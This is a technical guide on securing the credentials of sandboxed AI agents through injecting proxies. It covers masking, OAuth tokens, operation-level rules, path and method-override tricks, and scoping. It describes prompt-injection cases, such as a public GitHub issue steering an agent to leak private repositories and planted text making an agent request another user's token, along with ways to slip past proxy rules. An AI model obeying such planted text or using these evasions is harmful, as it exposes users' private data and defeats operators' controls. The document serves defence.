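Docker does not inspect WebSocket messages, so its masking does not cover them. A WebSocket connection begins with an HTTP request, which can carry a credential, and then switches to messages that are not HTTP responses. A server that repeated the original headers in one of these messages would return the secret unmasked. Varlock avoids the problem by not supporting WebSockets on hosts that have a credential rule.

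Splitting the secret also defeats the search. If a response contains the first half in one JSON field and the second half in another, neither field matches, but any program can join the two halves.

A secret can also get past masking if its form changes. Permit.io recognises hexadecimal, which is not among Docker's four forms. But it misses a secret whose letters have changed case or that contains JSON's `\uXXXX` escapes. Base64 is particularly hard to match because it encodes three bytes at a time, so encoding a secret together with a username can produce quite different characters from encoding the secret alone. For Basic authentication, Varlock masks the complete encoded header value as well as the secret.

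Adding more forms to the list does not solve this, because a server could rewrite a secret in endless ways that still let a reader recover it. It could reverse the string, for example, or put a space between the characters. If the approved service lets users run templates or queries over their own requests, an attacker can choose the transformation, and needs only one that the proxy doesn't recognise.

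Docker also applies masking only when the proxy has inserted a custom secret, so its documented filter does not protect the GitHub token that the built-in `github` service injects. Masking could not undo the leak in the comment either, because a stranger who opens a public issue in a browser gets the page directly from GitHub, without going through the proxy.

Masking is therefore useful against a server that repeats a header by accident, but an operator should not rely on it against an attacker. The vendors agree. Docker says that filtering cannot guarantee a secret stays hidden, Permit.io calls it best-effort, and varlock calls it "defense-in-depth, not a boundary". Varlock advises binding a secret only to hosts that the operator trusts not to return it. Before approving a host, an operator can send it a dummy credential and search the responses, including error messages, for that credential.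 This test can reveal an endpoint that repeats headers but cannot prove that none exists.

With some providers, the proxy can avoid sending the secret at all. Several cryptocurrency exchanges require each request to carry an HMAC, a short code computed from a secret key and the message. Varlock's template for one such exchange is:

*signature* = HMAC-SHA256(*secret*, *timestamp* + *method* + *path and query* + *body*)

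The provider uses its own copy of the secret to recompute the signature and checks that the two match. If it then echoes the request, the agent sees a signature that is valid only for that message. Varlock computes the signature outside the sandbox and blocks any request that contains the secret's placeholder, since the agent has no legitimate reason to send it. Amazon's cloud uses a similar signing scheme. GitHub's API expects the token itself, so signing cannot help the agent in the example.

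### Tokens that arrive in a response

A provider's response can also contain a newly issued secret, as happens during an OAuth sign-in. The client sends a temporary code or an earlier token to the provider's login address. The provider returns an access token for ordinary requests and usually a refresh token, which the client can exchange for more access tokens. Searching the response for known secrets will not find either token, because the provider has only just issued them.

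The proxy should hold both the access token and the refresh token. If the agent received them, it could copy them out of the sandbox like any other bearer credential. Losing the refresh token would be worse, because whoever holds it can keep getting new access tokens after the first one expires.

To keep the tokens out of the sandbox, the proxy has to identify the login response by its source and find the tokens by the response's structure. A Docker kit specifies the host and path of the login address. Docker's proxy intercepts the response from that address, extracts the tokens from their JSON fields and replaces them with useless placeholders. It can also write a credential file containing the placeholders, so that the agent's software finds the login it expects. When the agent later calls a host that the kit lists for the token, the proxy attaches the real token.

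This works only if the proxy knows the format. In Docker's newest kit format, the provider has to return the refresh token in a field called `refresh_token`, and the agent has to keep its credentials in a JSON file. A kit can also set `passthrough: true`, which sends the real tokens into the sandbox. The kit's author chooses that setting, so a developer should check for it before approving a third-party kit's sign-in.

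Keeping the agent out of the exchange is simpler. With Permit.io, the operator signs in through a browser, the gateway stores the resulting authorisation, and the proxy attaches a current access token to each request, renewing it when necessary. No token response passes through the sandbox, so the proxy has nothing to rewrite. Docker does something similar for OpenAI's Codex, which signs in on the host. Claude Code, Cursor and Droid ask the user to sign in from inside the sandbox, so Docker has to intercept the token response.

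A token that gets into the sandbox can outlast the session. Docker warns that an interactive sign-in within its cloud sandboxes can write credentials to files, which may then become part of a template or snapshot. Anyone who starts a sandbox from that template would receive them. Docker advises users to sign out and remove the files before capturing or moving a sandbox.

Ordinary API calls can return new credentials too. A client with sufficient permission can ask GitHub for a token that registers a new machine to run a repository's automated jobs. The request goes to `api.github.com` with the developer's token in the correct header, and GitHub returns the new token as a field in a normal JSON response. A proxy could extract it only if someone had written a rule for that response. The agent that comments on issues has no use for such a token, so the proxy should refuse the request that creates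 it.

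## Binding a credential to an operation

A request to post a comment and a request for a token that registers a new machine both go to `api.github.com` with the developer's token in the `Authorization` header. To allow the first and refuse the second, the proxy has to identify the operation, meaning the action GitHub would perform.

The proxy can usually identify an operation from the request's method and path. `POST /repos/example-org/docs/issues/42/comments` posts a comment, and `POST /repos/example-org/docs/actions/runners/registration-token` creates the token for registering a new machine. Sometimes the proxy also needs the body. GitHub uses `PATCH /repos/example-org/docs/issues/42` both to close an issue and to rewrite its text, so the proxy has to read the fields in the body to distinguish them.

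The proxy attaches a credential to a request only if the operator has allowed that credential for the request's operation. It identifies the operation from the method and path and, where those are not enough, from the query string or body. If it cannot identify the operation, it refuses the request.

Cruder limits cannot replace binding a credential to an operation. The healthcare proxy that Maiti describes limits destination, rate and payload size, but a request to delete a repository has no body, so a size limit that allows comments would also allow the deletion.

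### Rules for the example agent

The agent in the GitHub example needs two operations. In the format that NVIDIA's OpenShell uses, the rules for them look like this:

```
rules:
  - allow:
      method: GET
      path: "/repos/example-org/docs/issues"
  - allow:
      method: POST
      path: "/repos/example-org/docs/issues/*/comments"
```

GitHub's issue list includes the text of each issue, so the agent does not have to fetch issues one by one. To read earlier comments, the agent needs a third rule that allows `GET` on the comments path. GitHub treats every pull request as an issue, so these rules also let the agent list pull requests and comment on them.

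Even a rule list this short needs testing against the real service. GitHub splits long results into pages and puts the next page's URL in a response header. That URL identifies the repository by number, as in `/repositories/<id>/issues?page=2`, so the first rule would block it. The operator can allow the numbered path for this one repository, or have the agent request the original path with `page=2` added.

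If the operator later wants the agent to close issues, the rule for `PATCH` should allow only a body with a single field, `state`, set to `closed`. JSON parsers differ in how they handle a repeated field, so GitHub might use a value that the proxy ignored. The proxy can avoid this by writing a new body from the fields it checked and discarding the original.

### What else the same token can do

A proxy that checks only the host would attach the developer's token to any of the following requests. GitHub would carry out each one the token has permission for.

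| Operation | Method | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the repository | `DELETE` | `/repos/example-org/docs` |
| Make a private repository public | `PATCH` | `/repos/example-org/docs`, with the new visibility in the body |
| Add a deploy key, an SSH key for one repository | `POST` | `/repos/example-org/docs/keys` |
| Add an SSH key to the developer's account | `POST` | `/user/keys` |
| Invite a collaborator | `PUT` | `/repos/example-org/docs/collaborators/<username>` |

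Adding a key is especially useful to an attacker because they keep the private half, which works from any computer after the sandbox has stopped. Hiding the token then no longer limits them to the session.

Restricting the method alone is not enough. OpenShell's `read-write` preset allows `GET`, `HEAD`, `OPTIONS`, `POST`, `PUT` and `PATCH`, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. It would stop the agent from deleting the repository but allow every other request in the table. The example rule in fnox's documentation allows `GET`, `POST` and `PATCH` under one owner's repositories, so it would also let an agent make a private repository public.

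An operator can start from a broad preset and add deny rules for the dangerous operations. This takes less work than listing everything the agent needs, but a mistake in a deny rule leaves the operation open. One of NVIDIA's examples denies `POST` requests to `/repos/*/pulls/*/reviews`, the path for reviewing a pull request. GitHub's paths have two segments between `/repos/` and `/pulls/`, the owner and the repository. If `*` matches only one segment, as it usually does in formats that also have `**`, the rule never applies to a GitHub review. The same mistake in an allow rule would block legitimate requests, and the developer would soon notice.

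Deny rules also miss operations that the provider adds later and other names for the same resource. For example, a rule that denies `DELETE` on `/repos/example-org/docs` does not match the path that identifies the same repository by number.

### Safe methods and read-only access

An agent that only reads could have a simpler rule that allows nothing but `GET` requests. Cloudflare publishes a handler that forwards `GET` requests and logs any other request before refusing it with a 405 error.

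The rule depends on a convention in RFC 9110, the standard that defines HTTP's methods. Its section *GET* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines `GET` as a request to transfer a current representation of a resource. `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS` are "safe" methods. According to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a client using one does not ask the server to change anything, although the server may still log the request or keep statistics.

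The protocol does not enforce this. RFC 9110 mentions web software that puts actions in the address, such as `page?do=delete`, and makes the resource's owner responsible for disabling such actions when a request uses a safe method. An operator should therefore check that a provider follows the convention before relying on a `GET`-only rule. GitHub's REST API follows it, so the rule would block everything in the table above.

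Under a read-only rule, the agent could still read everything the token gives access to. With the developer's token, that includes the code and issues of every private repository the developer can open. An agent whose task concerns one repository's issues doesn't need the rest, so even a read-only rule should list the allowed paths.

A `GET` request can also carry data out. An agent that has read a private file can copy a passage into the query string of a request to another server, whose owner can then read it in the logs. The agent needs no credential for this, only a server that the sandbox is allowed to contact. NVIDIA warns that every endpoint an operator allows is a potential path for exfiltration. The method rule doesn't prevent this, because the request is an ordinary `GET`. A short list of reachable hosts and path rules that keep private files from reaching the agent both reduce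 the risk.

A `GET`-only rule blocks some harmless reads, such as `git clone`, which uses a `POST` to download a repository's contents. It also blocks `QUERY`, a newer method that http.dev's *HTTP Methods* lists as RFC 10008. `QUERY` lets a client send a body with a read-only request, and a comparison published by the IETF marks it as safe. A proxy with a list of allowed methods refuses `QUERY` until the operator adds it, while a proxy that only blocks `POST`, `PUT`, `PATCH` and `DELETE` lets through `QUERY` and any other method its author did not foresee.

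### When the provider reads the request differently

A path rule works only if the proxy and the provider interpret the path the same way. Because `..` in a path means "go up one level", a path can begin with `/repos/example-org/docs/` and still lead to another repository. If the proxy compares the text as written and the provider resolves the dots, the proxy approves one resource and the provider acts on another. A client can also percent-encode dots and slashes as `%2e` and `%2F`, and servers differ in when they decode them.

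The proxy should normalise the path to one standard form, check that form against the rules, and send the same form to the provider. It should refuse paths that remain ambiguous, such as those with an encoded slash or an encoded percent sign. OpenShell rejects encoded slashes by default. Some services need them, such as the npm registry, where package names can contain a slash, so NVIDIA lets the operator allow them for a single endpoint.

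Narrow patterns leave less room for these tricks. With Cloudflare's handlers, the operator writes the rule in JavaScript and can require the issue number to consist of digits:

```
const url = new URL(request.url);
const list = request.method === "GET" &&
  url.pathname === "/repos/example-org/docs/issues";
const comment = request.method === "POST" &&
  /^\/repos\/example-org\/docs\/issues\/[0-9]+\/comments$/.test(url.pathname);

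if (!list && !comment) {
  return new Response("Not allowed", { status: 403 });
}
```

JavaScript's URL parser resolves `..` segments, even if the client encoded the dots, so the code compares the resolved path. If the request passes, the handler should add the token and send the request to `url`, not to the agent's original address.

A client can also send the same query parameter twice with different values, and the provider may use either. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, OpenShell decodes the values and then requires every value of a repeated parameter to match the rule.

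The method in the request line may also differ from the one the server applies. Some web frameworks let a client send a `POST` with a header such as `X-HTTP-Method-Override` that makes the server treat it as a `DELETE` or another method. This supports clients and networks that allow only `GET` and `POST`. A proxy that reads only the request line would approve a `POST`, and the provider would perform a deletion. The proxy should remove these headers or, better, forward only the headers that the operation needs. Some frameworks also accept the override in a form field, usually called `_method`. If the API uses JSON, the proxy can prevent this by requiring a JSON body.

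### APIs that send every operation to one path

GitHub has a second API at `https://api.github.com/graphql`, where the path is always `/graphql` and the method is normally `POST`. The body contains the operation, written in the GraphQL language:

```
{"query": "mutation { addComment(input: {subjectId: \"<issue ID>\",
  body: \"The broken link now works.\"}) { clientMutationId } }"}
```

The word `mutation` marks a request that changes data, whereas `query` marks one that only reads it. The root field, `addComment`, identifies the action. A rule that checks only the method and path has to allow all of GitHub's GraphQL operations or none of them.

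Operators can easily miss this, as NVIDIA's own instructions show. In April 2026, the example policy in NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* limited the agent's REST requests to one repository but allowed every `POST` to `/graphql`. An agent could therefore read or change anything the token could reach through GraphQL, in any repository. By May, NVIDIA had replaced this rule with one that reads the request body and allows all queries but only the mutations `createIssue`, `updateIssue` and `addComment`.

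The newer rule does not restrict the repository. `addComment` identifies an issue by an opaque ID, so the agent can comment on any issue the token allows. Its queries can read any repository the token allows. In the tutorial, the developer creates a token with GitHub's `repo` scope, which covers all the developer's private repositories. NVIDIA says the policy denies API access to unlisted repositories, but this is true only of the REST rules.

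One GraphQL request can contain many root fields, so the proxy has to check them all. OpenShell allows the request only if every root field matches an allow rule and none matches a deny rule. A client can also give a field an alias, so the proxy has to match its rules against the field's real name.

Rules based on the operation's name are weaker, because the client chooses that name. One of NVIDIA's examples denies mutations whose names begin with `Admin`, but a hostile program can send the same mutation under another name.

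With persisted queries, the client sends only the hash or ID of a query stored on the server, so the proxy cannot read the operation. OpenShell rejects these requests unless the operator has registered the hash and recorded what the query does. MuleSoft's Omni Gateway instead passes persisted queries to the service without checking them. If the gateway's rules block an operation, a client could still run it as a persisted query, provided the service has one stored for it.

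For the agent that comments on issues, the best solution is for the proxy to refuse all requests to `/graphql`, since the REST API offers both operations the agent needs. This is somewhat inconvenient because GitHub's `gh` tool uses GraphQL for many commands, so the agent would have to call the REST paths directly, for example with `gh api`.

The Model Context Protocol creates the same difficulty. A client sends every tool call as a `POST` to one address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* shows an agent that makes pull requests through GitHub's MCP server at `https://api.githubcopilot.com/mcp/`. A host rule for this server, such as the one in Docker's `github` service, covers every tool the server offers. To narrow that access, the proxy has to read the body and check both the tool and its arguments, or connect the agent to a server that offers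 only the tools the agent needs.

A path rule does not cover operations sent as WebSocket messages either. OpenShell can check text messages against its rules, but it relays binary messages without rewriting the credentials in them. A proxy that cannot read a service's messages should refuse any connection to that service that carries a credential.

### Several operations in one request

Some APIs let a client combine operations to save time. Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365, accepts up to 20 requests in a single `POST` to a path ending in `/$batch`. The body lists a method and an address for each request, so a rule that allows the batch path allows every request in the batch.

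A proxy that supports batches has to parse the body, apply all its rules to each inner request, and refuse the whole batch if any of them breaks a rule. Forwarding only the permitted requests would be risky, because one request may depend on another. It is simpler to refuse the batch path and have the agent send its requests separately. This takes longer and may use more of the provider's rate limit, but the agent can still do all its permitted work.

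### Which branch a push changes

The agent in the GitHub example never pushes code, and its destination rule already keeps the token away from `github.com`, where Git sends its data. A coding agent usually has to push. Over HTTPS, the Git client first asks for the repository's list of branches, then sends a `POST` to `/example-org/docs.git/git-receive-pack`. NVIDIA's tutorial has a rule for this path, which limits pushes to one repository. The rule cannot limit them to one branch, because Git puts the branch in the body:

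```
<old commit> <new commit> refs/heads/fix-links
```

The body begins with one such entry for each branch or tag that the push changes. To delete a branch, the client sends zeros in place of the new commit. The packed files come afterwards, so a proxy can check the entries without first storing the whole upload. The entries don't show whether the new commit builds on the old one, so the proxy cannot tell from them whether a push erases part of a branch's history.

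*Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy that Anthropic built for Claude Code on the web, which runs the coding agent in a sandbox on a remote server. The Git client in the sandbox authenticates to the proxy with a credential of limited scope. The proxy verifies that credential and examines the Git exchange, for example to ensure that a push goes only to the configured branch. It attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub only after these checks.

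In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described pushes as limited to the session's current branch. By late November, Anthropic described a looser check, in which the proxy stops a session from deleting branches or pushing tags but lets GitHub decide which branches the session can update. GitHub applies the repository's protection rules to the account that the developer connected, so if that account can bypass a rule, the agent can too.

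GitHub has the full history, so it can enforce rules that a proxy cannot, such as forbidding pushes that rewrite a branch. But the protection now depends on each repository's settings. In a repository without protection rules, an agent assigned to `fix-links` can push to the main branch. A developer who administers the repository may be exempt from its rules, and the agent then has the same exemption. An operator who wants the older guarantee has to protect the other branches on GitHub and connect an account that cannot bypass the protection.

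Binding should also cover the repository. In July, Anthropic's proxy limited GitHub API requests to repositories that the user had attached to the session, and returned a 403 error if a setup script tried to download release files from any other repository. In September, however, Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warned that a session can access any repository visible to the connected GitHub account, and advised teams to restrict access on GitHub itself.

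### Typed tools or rules for HTTP

Many of these difficulties arise because the agent writes the HTTP request and the proxy has to interpret it. A typed tool avoids this by accepting only particular arguments. For the agent in the GitHub example, the operator could provide one tool that lists issues and another that posts a comment, given an issue number and comment text. The tool's code runs outside the sandbox, where it chooses the method, path and headers and adds the token. The agent cannot send a `DELETE`, an override header or a GraphQL mutation, because the tool has no arguments for them.

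A tool that takes a path as an argument still risks letting a caller reach resources outside the intended operation. Sanity's *Security hardening for sessions, docs paths, and schema validation* (2026) reports a fix for a tool called `read_docs`, which was supposed to fetch only pages under `/docs/`. Percent-encoded dots in the path let a caller reach other pages on the same host. An issue number is a safer argument, because the tool can reject anything that is not a whole number.

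`git`, package managers and existing scripts cannot use typed tools, but they can work unmodified with HTTP rules. Cloudflare adds that operators can write rules narrower than the provider's own permissions, which helps if the provider offers only a few broad ones.

Both approaches need maintenance when an API changes. If GitHub moved the comments path, a typed tool would fail until its author updated it, and an exact HTTP rule would refuse the new path until the operator updated the rule. Neither failure exposes the token. A broad pattern such as `/repos/example-org/docs/**` would keep working, but would also allow any operation that GitHub later added under that path. GitHub lets clients request a dated version of its REST API in a header. The proxy can set that header itself so that the agent cannot choose a version in which a path means something else. Someone else's MCP server can also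 add new functions, so the operator should list the permitted tools by name.

Operators are also tempted to fix a refusal with a rule that is too broad. In NVIDIA's tutorial, OpenShell refuses a `PUT` request to create one file, `hello_world.py`. The developer pastes the reason into a coding agent on their own machine, and the agent drafts a new policy for them to review. The policy that NVIDIA offers for comparison allows every method on every path below the repository's, so the sandboxed agent can also add deploy keys and collaborators. Allowing `PUT` on paths under `/contents/` would have been enough for the refused request.

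One rule in the same policy can undermine another. A separate block for Python's package tools lists `api.github.com` without the `protocol` field that turns on request rules. According to NVIDIA, such an endpoint accepts any HTTP method and path, so the restrictions in the GitHub block would not apply to a Python script. NVIDIA says that endpoints with a credential reject uninspected modes unless the operator opts in, which should keep the token out of that route. Permit.io's design also guards against this. *Credentials & Connections* explains that the operator references a stored credential in a particular rule and the proxy adds it to requests that match, so a looser rule for the same host lets the script connect without the token.

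An operator can find out which rules an agent needs by watching it work. OpenShell's `audit` mode logs violations but lets the requests through, so the operator should use it only with a test repository, a token that can access only that repository, and input that contains no text from strangers. The operator can then review the logged operations before switching to enforcement.

Two typed tools are the better choice for the agent that comments on issues. They are short, the agent needs nothing else from GitHub, and their arguments are hard to misinterpret. A coding agent does better with HTTP rules for reading, a Git proxy for pushes, and typed tools for the few other changes it has to make.

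## Binding a credential to an account, a caller and a period

Two typed tools would confine the agent in the GitHub example to listing issues and posting comments. The token behind them could still do anything the developer can, so a bug in one of the tools or a break-in at the proxy would expose all of that authority. To limit the damage, the operator has to restrict both the credential itself and the circumstances in which the proxy uses it. Engineers often call all of these limits "scope", but they restrict different things.

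| Question | Answer for the example agent | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| What may the token do? | Read issues and post comments | GitHub and the proxy |
| Which resources may it reach? | `example-org/docs` | GitHub and the proxy |
| Whose token is it? | The developer who started the agent | The proxy |
| Which programs may use it? | Those in one sandbox | The proxy |
| For how long, and how much? | One session, with a limit on comments | GitHub in part, and the proxy |

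*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, finds four weaknesses behind five documented incidents. Other programs could read the credentials, safeguards ran inside the process they were supposed to restrain, credentials allowed far more and lasted far longer than the task required, and services could not tell an agent's actions from its owner's. A proxy outside the sandbox helps with the first two, but the other two depend on which token the operator gives the proxy.

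### Permissions that the provider enforces

If the issuer restricts a token, the restriction holds even when the proxy fails. GitHub, for example, checks a token's permissions on its own servers, so an attacker who exploits a badly written path rule or steals the token can do no more than those permissions allow.

A GitHub personal access token is a string that a user creates in their account settings for programs to log in with. The older of the two kinds, now called classic, can access every repository and organisation that its owner can. GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, which let the owner choose the repositories and permissions. It also let organisations require approval for tokens that access their resources.

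For the agent that comments on issues, the developer can create a fine-grained token that covers only `example-org/docs` and can only read and write issues, then store it for the proxy in place of the output of `gh auth token`. GitHub would then refuse requests to delete the repository, make it public, add a key or invite a collaborator, even if the proxy forwarded them. The permission is still broader than the task, because writing issues includes closing them and editing their text, so the proxy's method and path rules have to exclude those operations.

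GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists several things that fine-grained tokens cannot do, including access several organisations at once or use Packages, GitHub's package registry. A developer whose agent needs a private package may have to create a classic token. It is better to give the proxy two tokens than one broad token for everything, and to limit the classic one to reading packages and bind it to the registry's host.

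Many agent tools still rely on long-lived credentials. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% need credentials, 53% use static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth.

An experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University gives some evidence of what provider-side restrictions achieve after a leak. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* reports that the researchers published 300 decoy software images on eight public registries over four months, each containing API keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not advertise the images, but bots found them, extracted the keys and tested them.

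Attackers spent the entire balance of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys that had full permissions. In the second round of the experiment, some keys had restricted permissions, and attackers made no calls with these that consumed model tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis conclude that the bots can tell the two kinds of key apart.

The result is encouraging, but it concerns strangers who find a key and want to use a model at someone else's expense. An agent that calls a model needs a key that permits those calls, and an attacker who steers the agent can make them too. A provider's restrictions can therefore block the attacker only from operations the agent does not need.

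### Public and private repositories under one token

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025, shows how an agent can leak private data when one token covers resources with different audiences. It describes a user who has a public repository and a private one, and whose agent is connected to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server. A stranger opens an issue in the public repository. The agent reads the issue while doing ordinary work, and the text induces it to disclose data from the private repository.

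Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability in the integration, but its researchers told DevClass that the server's code had no flaw and the problem was architectural. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works with the user's account, so the agent can also reach private information. Invariant's researchers said that developers could avoid the attack by checking each action before approving it, but suspected that many choose "always allow".

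A token that covered only the public repository would have stopped the attack, because GitHub would have refused to return the private data. A destination rule would not have helped, because every request went to GitHub. A method rule would not have helped much either, since an agent that maintains repositories has good reasons to read files and write text.

If an agent needs both repositories, an operator might create one token that can only read the private repository and another that can only write to the public one. But an agent that can use both tokens in one session can still carry out the attack, by reading a private file with the first and publishing its contents with the second. To prevent this, the operator has to run the two tasks in separate sandboxes, with one token each, and let nothing pass from the private task to the public one without review.

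Another disadvantage of the developer's own token is that the agent's comments appear under the developer's name, so readers cannot tell which ones the agent wrote. A separate GitHub account for the agent solves this, and the organisation can give that account access to only one repository. A token created from the account cannot exceed the account's access, even if the developer selects too many permissions when creating it.

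### Whose credential the proxy selects

A proxy on one developer's computer holds one person's credentials, but a proxy that serves a company may hold GitHub tokens for hundreds of people and has to select the right one for each request.

Suppose Alice and Bob both use the company's proxy, and their agents send a header naming the stored token they want, such as `alice-github`. An attacker can plant text in an issue that gets Alice's agent to write `bob-github` instead. The proxy would attach Bob's token to the request from Alice's agent, and the attacker could reach repositories that Alice cannot open. Making the identifiers long and random gives little protection, because they appear in logs and configuration files that nobody treats as secret.

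The proxy should therefore identify the user itself. Posta's *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* describes how agentgateway does this. When the agent's software connects, the user logs in through the company's identity provider, which issues a signed statement of who they are. The gateway verifies the signature on each call and looks up the stored token by the user's identity and the resource the agent is requesting. Planted text that names Bob does not change the lookup, because neither value comes from a field where the agent can write Bob's name.

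If the gateway has no token for that user and resource, it refuses the call and returns a web address where the user can grant access in their own browser. The gateway then stores the resulting tokens under that user's identity. Posta, who writes for the gateway's vendor, acknowledges the design's drawback, which is a database holding every user's tokens for every service.

The two values do not identify the agent. Posta emphasises that tokens belong to a user rather than a session, so Alice does not have to log in to GitHub each time she starts work. But if she runs one agent that comments on issues and another that writes code, both would get the same GitHub token unless a separate policy distinguishes them. Adding the agent to the lookup would let her give each one a token that suits its task.

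### When the store holds the wrong person's token

A correct lookup still returns the wrong token if someone else's token is stored at that location. Luo, Wang and colleagues reported 16 such failures in *Back to the Future*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference. All of them arise when a user first links an account.

Some platforms manage OAuth tokens for many separately developed agents. Such a platform runs a token manager, which stores a "connection" for each combination of tool, agent and user. The agent's server keeps only a connection ID, which is not secret, and proves its own identity with an API key. When the agent needs the tool, the token manager either hands the token to the agent's server or acts as a credential-injecting proxy, forwarding the call with the token attached.

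During an OAuth sign-in, a temporary code passes through the user's browser and is then exchanged for a token. The standard has safeguards that tie this exchange to the user who started the login, but they are designed for a single program that both identifies the user and handles the code. In this setup, the agent's server identifies the user and the token manager handles the code, and the standard does not define how the two should coordinate.

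Five of the cases let one user of an agent take over another user's account. The attacker starts linking an account and sends the resulting login URL to the victim. The victim opens it and approves the request, or the provider approves it automatically because the victim has agreed before. The token manager then stores the victim's token in the attacker's connection. The attacker's agent then uses the victim's account, even though every lookup works as designed.

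To prevent this, the token manager must check that the user who finishes the login is the one who began it. It cannot see who is logged in to the agent's website, so it sends the browser there, and the agent's server reports the user's identity. This fix created a flaw in two Microsoft services, where an attacker could change the browser's return address and collect the code. Requiring that address to match a registered one exactly, without wildcards, fixes this. For agents inside a messaging app, the browser often cannot return to the conversation, so Microsoft's Copilot Studio asks the user to copy a PIN into the chat.

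In three more cases, a user's consent to one agent could carry over to another. A program registers with a provider under a client ID, and some platforms used a single client ID for all the agents they hosted. A provider that has recorded a user's consent for that ID may approve a hostile agent on the same platform without asking the user again. Luo and colleagues advise registering a separate client ID for each agent built by an outside developer.

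The last six cases also crossed between tools. The attacker creates an agent with a tool whose login server they control, and gets the victim to open a link. The victim's browser passes through a genuine provider's login, but the token manager has recorded the login as belonging to the attacker's tool, so it sends the authorization code to the attacker's server. This makes the token manager a confused deputy, similar to the destination errors described earlier. In Copilot Studio, one click let an attacker enter a victim's agent under the victim's identity, even though the agent was restricted to the victim's organisation. Microsoft has fixed this. The general remedy is to give every tool of every agent its own return address and have the token manager check that the address matches the tool that started the login.

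Several of the other vendors had not fixed their products when Luo and colleagues gave the talk. Their findings and agentgateway's lookup lead to a rule with two halves, one for reading from the store and one for writing to it:

The proxy selects a credential by user, agent and resource, and it gets the identities of the user and agent from a source that the agent cannot alter. It stores a new credential for a user only if that user began and completed the login for the same agent and tool.

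### Which programs in the sandbox may use it

Even when a proxy injects the right user's token, it may not identify which program sent the request. The agent's software is only one of many programs in a sandbox. An installed package can run its own code, and a proxy that trusts all traffic from the sandbox's network cannot distinguish the package's requests from the agent's.

In an August 2025 attack, malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, exploited GitHub logins that were already active on developers' machines. @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策* summarises Docker's analysis of the attack. When installed, the package ran a script that used the developer's own AI tools to search the machine for secrets. It then used the active login to upload the results to a public repository in the developer's account. The attackers also stole GitHub tokens and used them to make private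 repositories public.

A proxy would have kept the tokens out of the package's reach, so the attackers could not have stolen them. It might not have prevented the upload, because a package in the sandbox can get the proxy to attach the token just as the agent can.

The smallest caller that a proxy can identify with confidence is usually the whole sandbox. The proxy could try to distinguish programs within the sandbox, for example by looking up which one opened the connection through the operating system, but this is unreliable. The agent works by starting programs such as `git` and `gh`, and a hostile package can start them too. If the package can get administrator rights in the sandbox, it can also change what the operating system reports.

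| How the proxy recognises a caller | Who can pass as that caller |
|---|---|
| Its position on the network | Any program on that network |
| A password, login token or placeholder kept in the sandbox | Any program that has read it and can reach the proxy |
| An instance ID supplied by the sandbox's runtime | Any program in that sandbox |

With Cloudflare's outbound Workers, the container runtime gives the handler an instance ID, and the handler looks up the credential stored for that instance. The program in the sandbox does not send the ID, so it cannot claim another one.

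Docker approaches the problem through the secrets. With `--sandbox`, a developer can attach a stored service secret to one sandbox instead of leaving it available to all of them. For the example agent, the command would be:

```
sbx secret set github --sandbox docs-agent
```

The two designs differ when a sandbox has no credential of its own. Cloudflare's example looks up the key only by the instance's ID, so an instance without an entry gets no working key. In Docker, a sandbox-scoped secret takes precedence over a global one, and removing the sandbox-scoped secret restores the global one if it exists. A developer who deletes the narrow token to cut off an agent could therefore give it the broad token that their other projects use. The developer can avoid this by storing no global secret for a service whose access differs between sandboxes.

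Either way, everything in the sandbox shares the credential. The operator can reduce the risk by giving each task its own sandbox and installing as little as possible in it. The agent that comments on issues needs no third-party packages beyond its own software, so there is little reason to run it in the same sandbox as a project's build tools.

### Installation and running

Packages often run their own scripts during installation, before the agent has started its task. Installation may require a registry password, but it doesn't require a GitHub token for posting comments.

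Docker's kits can declare a credential for the install phase or the runtime phase. Before the agent launches, the proxy stops adding credentials for domains that only the install phase needs. However, a domain stays available for injection if any runtime credential targets it, even under a different service name. If a kit declares the same service for both phases, Docker applies the runtime settings throughout, so a narrower rule written for installation has no effect.

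Cloudflare lets the operator's program change the rules of a running sandbox. In Cloudflare's example, the program permits only `github.com` and `npmjs.org`, runs `npm install`, and then blocks all HTTP traffic. For the example agent, an operator could replace the final step with a handler that allows only the two GitHub operations. This is more flexible than a fixed phase, because the operator can reopen the network if the task later needs another package.

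Neither method removes code that a hostile package has left behind. The package can behave normally during installation and wait until the proxy begins to attach the GitHub token. Separating the phases protects each phase's credentials from misuse in the other, but the rules for the runtime phase still have to assume that hostile code may be present. It is safer to install the packages in one sandbox and copy only the finished output into another.

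### Expiry when the proxy renews the token

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works, but even a one-hour limit would not have stopped attackers from using the keys in the first round of the decoy-key experiment. They used half of the Amazon keys within 51 seconds of publication, 93% within five minutes and all of them within 15 minutes.

The OpenAI keys followed a different pattern. Bots tested them soon after publication and then left them alone for several weeks. About a month after the last update, somebody emptied one account in less than a day. Help Net Security quotes the researchers' guess that sellers hold tested keys until they find a buyer. Even with a lifetime of a week, that key would have expired before the account was emptied.

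A token's expiry limits an agent's access much less when the agent is behind a proxy, because the proxy renews the token. To cut off an attacker who controls the agent, the operator also needs to put a time limit on the proxy's rule, after which the proxy stops attaching and renewing the token.

*ProofStudio* (2026), a web service for writing machine-checked proofs, limits how long it holds the keys that users supply for AI models. The server keeps each key only in memory and deletes it when the session ends, by default after 100 minutes. This design responds to a breach in October 2026 at OpenCode Console, another service that handled users' keys. Deleting a key from the server does not make it expire, so the service also recommends that users disable or replace the key at the provider afterwards.

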